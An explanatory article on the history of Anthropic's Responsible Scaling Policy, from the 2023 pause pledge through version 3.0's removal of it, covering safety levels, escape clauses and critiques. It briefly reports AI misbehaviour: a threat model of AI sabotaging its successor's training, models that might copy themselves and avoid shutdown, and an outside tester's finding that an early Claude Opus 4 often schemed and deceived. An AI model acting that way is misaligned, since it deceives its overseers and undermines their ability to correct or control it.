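# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 and the end of its pledge to pause

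## What is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and what happened on 24 February 2026?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first published it in September 2023. On 24 February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, the company replaced the whole text with version 3.0. It also released two new kinds of document: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models already in use.

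Version 3.0 omitted the pause pledge, the central promise of the earlier policy. Since 2023 Anthropic had publicly said it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition with the pledge, required the company, if security fell behind, to pause training of any model at least as capable as the one it could not yet protect. Semafor described this as a binary trigger and reported that Anthropic had dropped it. People disagree about how unconditional the pledge was, but Version 3.0 contains no promise to stop training that applies regardless of what rivals do.

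Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pledge by separating the company's own plans from a more demanding set of industry-wide recommendations. The recommendations are safeguards that Anthropic thinks all frontier developers should have, but it does not promise to meet them alone. Anthropic grades itself publicly on the goals in the Roadmap, but it called such targets "nonbinding" when it announced the change (Anthropic, 2026). Every three to six months, it must also produce a new Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. A few promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained,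 or until it loses its lead. Version 3.0 counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic has since revised that definition.

### The company and its models

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. It is based in San Francisco, and its chief executive is Dario Amodei. In November 2026 it completed the biggest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

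*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) addresses why people who fear a catastrophe from AI would build the most powerful models they can. Amodei argues that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that a careful company at the front can change how the others behave. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". One way it works is through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. The RSP was meant to spread in a similar way. Amodei admits that a company in the lead has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field.

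A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to work on security and on alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits human values and intentions.

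Deploying a model means letting people use it. In the RSP, those people include Anthropic's employees as well as its customers, so a model can be deployed for some time before the public hears of it. The difference between training and deploying matters for the pledge because a promise not to train a dangerous model keeps it from existing, while a company that promises only not to sell it may still have it on its servers, where someone could steal it or it could do damage from inside.

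A model's weights are the internal numbers that training produces. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as the settings that make up the model's digital "brain". Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that Anthropic places around its own service. A thief can probably also remove the refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model with a modest amount of extra training, a risk that Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2. So even the most careful rules about customers offer little protection if the weights leak. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that securing the weights was one of the main reasons for the November delay.

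How much security model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND, an American research institute, has drawn up a scale of security levels for protecting weights, and the two highest, SL4 and SL5, concern attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic's February announcement quotes RAND's assessment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

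"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the policy. In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic defines it as the risk of the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Fraud, misinformation and other everyday abuses fall under the company's separate Usage Policy. Anthropic also chose not to adopt the definition in any statute, such as California's AI safety law SB 53, and deals with legal duties in other documents. The dangers that version 3.0 covers are of four kinds:

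- Help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- Help for better-equipped groups with new weapons of this sort, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.
- Sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily, for instance one that tampers with the training of its successor inside an AI company.
- Automation of research in fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power between countries, AI research above all.

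### If a model can do X

The pledge took the form of if-then commitments: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place first. For example, suppose a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to put stronger filters around such a model, good enough to withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help out of it. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, though not against a state that had singled Anthropic out. The filters are classifiers, AI systems that check what users type and what the model answers, and block content of concern. The main threat to them is the jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

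Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to show that a model fell well short of the dangerous ability or else treat the model as having it. If the required safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights. It switched on the stronger safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and later wrote that doing so had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

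The dangerous ability in such a promise is called a capability threshold. It is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 had four thresholds. Two concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for people with basic training and the other for state weapons programs with moderate resources. The other two concerned AI research. A model would cross the lower one once it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one once it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

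The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each set had a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft. ASL-2 was the baseline, and included published descriptions of each model, enforcement of the usage rules, and security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was the stronger set in the weapons example, and Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard alone to occupy about 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Before October 2024, "ASL" also referred to the models themselves, so older texts may use the term "ASL-3 model". Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about the models that would need them.

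It never did so. Version 3.0 keeps the levels only as labels for the safeguards Anthropic already has. For more capable models, the industry-wide recommendations say that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not lead to a catastrophe, and they suggest what such an argument would probably need. This standard allows for methods nobody has thought of yet, but it is harder to check than a list of controls. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ a great deal on what makes a good risk assessment.

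### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether Anthropic goes ahead with a model. They had this power before the rewrite and still have it under the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The officer can also propose changes to the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, receives complaints that the company has violated it, and makes the judgment calls about what it means. Staff who would rather not complain to the officer can complain anonymously to at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

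The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) sit above these two. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose the board. The board and the trust receive information about most decisions on models but do not vote on them. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to share a decision to deploy with both bodies before going ahead. Now they share it promptly after approving a Risk Report.

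The exception concerns marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what other developers' models already pose. For example, Anthropic might argue that releasing a dangerous model changes little because a rival already sells one just as dangerous. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The policy lets the trustees block a risk decision outright only in this case, which involves the argument most open to abuse.

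The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees are therefore consulted on a rewrite like version 3.0 but do not vote on it, though they may have influence through their part in choosing directors. Since April 2026 they have also been able to call for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

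### The versions

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy. The idea goes back to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic credits METR's framework in version 2.2.

- **1.0, 19 September 2023.** The original policy.
- **2.0, 15 October 2024.** Introduces capability thresholds under that name, makes the safeguard requirements less prescriptive and keeps the pledge.
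- **2.1, 31 March 2025.** Adds the threshold for state weapons programs and splits the one for AI research in two.
- **2.2, 14 May 2025.** Narrows ASL-3 security, so that it no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders.
- **3.0, 24 February 2026.** The rewrite, without the pledge.
- **3.1, 2 April 2026.** Clarifies the threshold for AI research and adds that Anthropic may still pause when the policy does not require it.
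- **3.2, 29 April 2026.** Gives the trust its powers over outside review, and regular briefings.
- **3.3, 26 May 2026.** Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- **3.4, 8 July 2026.** Revises the threshold for AI research again, and limits the fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

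On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest. It had published four versions in the policy's first 20 months, then five between February and July 2026. Most of the later revisions are small, and Anthropic said version 3.1 was a response to readers who had found two passages unclear. But Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research twice in under five months, and its remaining promises to delay largely depend on that definition.

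Anthropic describes the February rewrite as an honest correction, made before its models reached risk levels it did not believe one company could handle alone. Its critics call it a broken promise, arguing that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors refuse to pause.

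## Where did the 2023 pledge come from, and how was it presented?

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising on responsible scaling policies, a new kind of document. A week after Anthropic's first policy came out, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which explains the if-then idea behind such policies. METR credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organization. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

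At the time, Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He helped METR define such policies and argue for them in public, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0, which dropped the pause pledge.

METR applied the idea to a model that could coach a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the developer couldn't block the dangerous answers, it would have to stop everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If it couldn't secure the model's weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. METR thought a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction or automate AI research.

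### What the policies were for

Looking back in February 2026, Karnofsky gave three goals for the 2023 work, as a personal account rather than METR's:

- **Pressure on companies to build safeguards.** Once a company has said publicly that a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections, it would be embarrassing to fall short, so people there will work hard to have the protections ready.
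- **A testbed for regulation.** Governments can more easily require a safeguard if many companies already use it or agree that it matters.
- **Shared knowledge of the risks.** Companies would tie their tests to specific ways a model could do harm, and everyone would have a better idea of whether models were becoming dangerous.

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal, though many people at the time assumed it was and called the project unrealistic for that reason. By his account, none of the three goals needed ironclad commitments.

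The texts of 2023 mostly support this. METR wrote that the policies would help developers decide which protections to build first and would serve as a "testbed" for later rules. But a pause was more central to the thinking than Karnofsky's list suggests. METR hoped to win over people who wanted a moratorium by arguing that AI development would halt when dangerous abilities appeared, if the tests were accurate enough. Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even an early policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency about safeguards and by making a pause more likely if companies could not build them quickly enough.

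### What version 1.0 required

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. It modeled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous pathogens.

On the second page, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more powerful models sooner than it could put the required safeguards in place. By scaling it meant any broad increase in a system's capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

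The sentence does not mention competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when judging how much danger a model added, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. It did keep an exception for an extreme emergency.

**ASL-2** covered Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time. A model at this level might offer some information about weapons, but nothing reliable enough to add much to what a search engine could find. Anthropic already did most of what the level required. It also had to test for signs of ASL-3 every three months, and every time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training techniques as extra computing power.

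**ASL-3** applied to a model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. To test for those signs, Anthropic drew up five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. One was to write a simple computer worm controlled by a language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

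Anthropic deliberately set these thresholds low so that a model would reach them while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Because Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, it could expect to catch models before they became dangerous.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 security ready, which in this version meant making theft expensive even for states. It also had to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to employees who needed it. Anthropic could deploy the model only after leading experts had spent many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying, and failing, to get seriously useful help with a catastrophe. It would also monitor its own employees' use of the model and keep the records for at least 30 days.

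If a test for the next level gave a warning during training, Anthropic had to follow a set procedure:

1. If the security for that level was ready, switch it on and continue training.
2. If it wasn't, stop training and work out how dangerous the model really was.
3. If the warning proved to be a false alarm, write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
4. If the model was close to the next level, wait until that level had a definition and its security was in place.
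5. If the model had already passed the level, lock down the weights at once and have senior executives decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

**ASL-4** had no definition yet, but Anthropic promised to have ASL-4 tests ready before it trained its first ASL-3 model, ASL-5 tests before its first ASL-4 model, and so on. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of danger in a field such as biological weapons, copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world, or greatly boost a malicious AI program. Protecting such a model could mean making theft prohibitively expensive for a state, even one with help from many Anthropic employees and the model itself. Anthropic expected this to take new research and several years of planning. Under the fourth step of the procedure, it would have to stop training if it came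 close to ASL-4 before it had done that work. The pledge was therefore likely to be most burdensome at the higher levels, which Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail.

### Who spoke of a pause, and who mentioned conditions

Anthropic (2023) presented the pause cautiously in *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. It wrote that the safety levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. It called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to revise them quickly. It assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products, and compared the policy to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft.

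Anthropic gave the pause more prominence in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government as the government prepared for an international AI Safety Summit. The company described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally". It did not discuss, in this text or the announcement, what it would do if its rivals did not pause.

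Amodei didn't discuss it either in his speech at the summit on 1 November 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, described each level as an if-then rule. If a system showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic "will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until it had certain safeguards. Amodei had spent 10 to 20 percent of his working time over three months on the policy, writing several drafts from scratch. He advised other companies to tell staff clearly that missing a safety deadline would directly affect the company's ability to keep training models and ship products on time. He also called Anthropic's policy a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect.

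Karnofsky's writing from the same period is more guarded. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage, and argued for a broad consensus on "conditional pausing", which means pausing if AI has dangerous abilities without adequate protection. Karnofsky hoped this consensus would lead to well-enforced regulation. The post does not say that one company should stop alone.

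A year later, Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), added to the if-then formula a promise that the developer will, "if needed", delay deployment or development until the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky (2024) repeated the formula in a follow-up that December. The primer warns that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. It also suggests, as METR's 2023 article had in similar terms, that early commitments could include an escape clause in case a less careful developer is about to pull ahead. Its description of Anthropic's own policy, however, says only that the company commits to pause as needed to keep its promises.

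Anthropic continued to describe the pledge in firm terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, opens with a summary that calls the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called its policy the first of its kind. Around the same time, Amodei told Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, that Anthropic's commitments "have held up pretty well" so far, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

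Anyone relying on these company statements would have thought that a pause depended only on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. They would also have read that the policy was likely to change. To learn that a developer might go ahead because its rivals had, they would have needed to read the policy closely, or the more general explanations by METR and Karnofsky. Some employees put the pledge even more strongly in conversations with outsiders.

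### Why regulation looked likely

The policy came out at a hopeful time for people who wanted AI laws. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, had begun to warn publicly of catastrophe a few months earlier. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from Anthropic and other companies. A US executive order that fall mentioned the possibility that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or could itself evade human control. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, which Anthropic supported, according to its *Policy Recap Q4 2023*. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator were talking about responsible scaling by the time METR's article appeared. Karnofsky later wrote that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026.

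The Carnegie Endowment primer gives a possible timetable. Over one to two years, more companies and other institutions would publish voluntary commitments and learn which were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would start to follow, and governments might be able to write the proven practices into law as soon as about two years after the primer came out. On that schedule, a company would not have had to keep a burdensome promise alone for long.

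Until laws arrived, Anthropic was counting on a "race to the top". It said in its announcement that it hoped that if other frontier developers adopted the same standard, competition would push them all to solve safety problems, because each would need the solutions before building its next model. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety* reported that Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told a newspaper in October 2023 that the hope was for competitors to adopt similar policies. At the summit, Amodei extended the idea to governments, saying they could also build on each other's work.

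The argument depends heavily on the pause. If a company can keep training without the safeguards, it loses much less by not having them, so it has less incentive to solve the safety problems first.

### Who followed Anthropic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the next leading developers to publish detailed frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment primer compares them as they stood in 2024, and their promises to stop differ considerably. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. If a model became too capable before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols",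 and would choose the safeguards case by case.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies said they would publish similar frameworks before the Paris summit. They agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This was also a pause pledge, though each company would choose its own thresholds. METR keeps an index of the resulting frameworks, *Published company policies*, and states that including a document does not mean endorsing it.

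By this measure the race to the top worked, since within two years of Anthropic's policy many of its competitors had promised to publish similar policies. But in 2024, none of the companies had yet had to keep to its policy when doing so was difficult. According to the primer, even the best models were not close to the abilities that would call for the stronger safeguards.

### The objection that such policies would displace a pause

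Some people who wanted AI development to stop at once thought Anthropic's policy made this harder to achieve. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress toward human-level AI should stop, but voiced much louder support for responsible scaling. As a result, when the two lobbied for a stop, people told them that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also accused Amodei of using the policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position. A reader replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as someone who would like a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass.

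Others doubted that the policies would make scaling responsible. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (simeon_c, 2023) argued that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and let companies oversell what they delivered. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post written after the UK summit, conceded that Anthropic had something approaching a responsible policy for deployment, assuming that a model was safe to create and test. But it found that no company had anything close to a responsible policy on which models to train.

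METR changed its article in response to such criticism. The original version, preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. On 26 October 2023, METR rewrote the paragraph to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. According to a footnote, readers had worried that the article might give the impression that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one.

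*We're Not Ready* appeared the next day. In it Karnofsky favored an immediate global pause if everyone shared the same view of the risks, but feared that campaigning for one would produce a partial measure, such as a ban in some countries that sent researchers to others. On the worry about displacement, Karnofsky argued that if the public strongly supported regulation, governments would treat the companies' policies as a minimum and go further. If it didn't, having conditional pauses in industry standards would itself be a major benefit. That benefit depended on companies keeping their conditional pauses when political support was weak. By Karnofsky's later account, support turned out to be weak, and Anthropic removed its pause.

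Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, made a more combative case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, and should press companies and governments to adopt that condition. The plan was to start with voluntary commitments and then turn them into law. Hubinger wrote that governments are very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of the companies have committed to safety standards and the rest are charging ahead.

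At the start of 2025, a reader who reviewed the post found it mostly reasonable but thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. The reader saw no likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies if powerful AI arrived soon, and noted that Anthropic had still not written its own ASL-4 requirements. The reader also thought the post should have said directly that companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily until they reached a reasonable level of safety. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of the plan.

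## How binding was the pledge before 2026?

Anthropic could get out of the pledge without breaking its own rules. It could use an escape clause, which let it relax its safeguards if someone else was building AI recklessly, or it could rewrite the policy. It never used an escape clause, but it revised the policy three times before 2026, and several of the changes made a pause less likely.

### The escape clauses

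In 2023, METR worried that careful developers might slow down while careless ones went ahead as fast as they could, so it suggested an exception. A developer could continue scaling if it thought the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included. The developer had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. It also had to make clear that the danger was immediate and came partly from its own systems.

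The exception in version 1.0 was much narrower. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help stop it. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible, but it did not promise to admit that its own models had become dangerous.

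In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this with a broader footnote, under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add only a little to the danger. A year earlier, it had refused to count rivals' models as part of the existing risk. Using the new clause would require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But it no longer had to consult a government first, and it didn't adopt METR's proposal to try lobbying before lowering safeguards.

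The footnote, which made the pledge conditional from October 2024, stayed in versions 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 covers what the company considered the most notable changes. It does not mention the footnote, and it describes that version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Some outsiders noticed anyway. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from that month, quotes both the old and new clauses. Its author accepted the basic idea but wanted a much louder admission, such as an estimate of how many deaths a year to expect because of Anthropic. Karnofsky later doubted that using an escape clause would alarm anyone. He thought that in a political climate like that of early 2026, other companies would mainly learn that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient.

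### The power to revise

The board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences, but it did not need a regulator or an outside auditor to agree. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level.

Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked what a commitment meant if a company could walk it back without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, citing its "defined process" for changes. The process did slow changes down. Karnofsky began pushing in February 2025 for what became version 3.0, and it took a year. But the process didn't limit what Anthropic could change, so anyone relying on the pledge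 was also relying on the board to keep it.

### Version 2.0: an argument in place of fixed tests

Under version 1.0, a model's results on set tasks could trigger ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the fixed tests and promised an affirmative case, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case had four parts:

- An account of the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to do catastrophic harm.
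- Test results showing that the model lacked the necessary skills, with checks that it had not failed merely because the tests were badly designed.
- Evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out the dangerous ability, even from a version of the model without safety training.
- An informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

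Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or give false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic raised the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. According to a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by three days in its latest round.

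Another change made a pause in training less likely. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to stop a training run if a warning came partway through and the next level's security wasn't ready. Under version 2.0, it would pause a run if the new model was at least as capable as an existing model that needed ASL-3 security but didn't yet have it. For the first model to cross a threshold, the policy relied mainly on interim measures, with withdrawal or deletion as a last resort. By version 2.2, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. It still promised to run pause exercises and to warn people inside the company that a pause might happen.

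Parts of version 2.0 were stricter than the original. Anthropic promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, and to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 safeguards. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

It also added a threshold for AI research and put a number on a dramatic speedup in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It got this figure by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements after pretraining. A model would cross the threshold if AI progress reached, or was on course to reach, two years' worth of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 ×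 35). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that nobody can measure effective compute directly, so estimates are noisy, and that by the time anyone has observed a 1,000-fold gain over the past year, progress will already be faster than that.

The post's main complaint was that the procedure for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards were good enough, amounted to little more than the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The author applied what some people in AI safety call the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is skeptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would keep a company safe even with someone like LeCun in charge. The author thought Version 2.0 failed because it had neither specific promises nor strong outside auditing.

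A commenter replied that the new text was clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against. The author came to agree that dropping the lists of specific measures was reasonable, since nobody yet knew which would work best and Anthropic could waste resources on the wrong ones. But the author still thought a strong policy needed outside auditors. That seems right, because although an argument can be a better guide to risk than a fixed test, it won't bind a company that both writes and evaluates it.

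### Version 2.1: no promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to have tests for ASL-4 ready before it trained its first ASL-3 model, but it withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025. Anthropic explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

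The same update filled in part of what was missing. Anthropic now expected a model to need ASL-4 protection if it crossed either of the two higher thresholds, one for state weapons programs and the other for a dramatic speed-up of AI progress. For the speed-up threshold, that protection included security against theft by states.

Less than two months later, Anthropic treated a model as needing ASL-3, and Lovely accused it of abandoning one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and later pointed to the new thresholds. Lovely replied that Anthropic had also promised specific tests to give early warning of the next level, and these were still missing. Anthropic had followed the policy in force in May 2025 but not the 2023 version.

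### Version 2.2: which insiders count

Version 2.2, the next revision, took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had covered threats from Anthropic's own staff, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal model weights. Anthropic defined them as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

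Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold. For a model that could help amateurs make weapons, it said the danger was that many people would get unguarded access. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of question was more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For a model that could do a junior researcher's job, its main worry was that the model would sabotage work inside the company.

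The argument is plausible, but the timing was awkward, because Anthropic announced about a week later that it was activating ASL-3. Karnofsky has since said that people inside the company were confused about what the security standard required. Some staff thought that even technically skilled colleagues with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights. Karnofsky considered this unrealistic in the time available, and thought Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without some of the controls it had built. If the stricter reading was correct, Anthropic was about to fall short of its own policy and changed the requirement just before it applied.

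### What ASL-3 forced Anthropic to do

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. In internal tests, the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on making biological weapons. Lovely reported that Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to use it to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not clearly rule it out. It called the move "precautionary and provisional" and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. The policy required Anthropic to prove a model safe, so applying ASL-3 despite the uncertainty was what the policy intended.

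The main new protection was a set of filters, which Anthropic called constitutional classifiers, for dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic also improved its detection of jailbreaks and paid outsiders who found them. To protect the weights, it put a lot of work into limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes them slow to steal and gives the company more time to notice.

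Karnofsky counts the classifiers as a partial success for the policy. Researchers prioritized them largely because of it, and he believes Anthropic's models would not otherwise have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects. Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply inside products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to apply the same rules. Anthropic also wrote a public report on the safeguards. Afterward, when someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

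But Karnofsky is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort. He thinks the policy helped Anthropic build up its security staff and capacity, but may have drawn attention away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Nine months after the launch, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

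The policy also left out some dangers. According to a comment under Lovely's article, Apollo, an outside group that Anthropic had hired to test the model for sabotage, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. Version 2.2 had no threshold for deception, so Apollo's warning did not trigger the pledge.

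### Claude Opus 4.6 and the next level

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards in February 2026, while version 2.2 of the policy was still in force. By then the two higher thresholds mattered most. Unless the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were satisfied that a new model was well short of both, Anthropic would need safeguards it had not built or fully defined.

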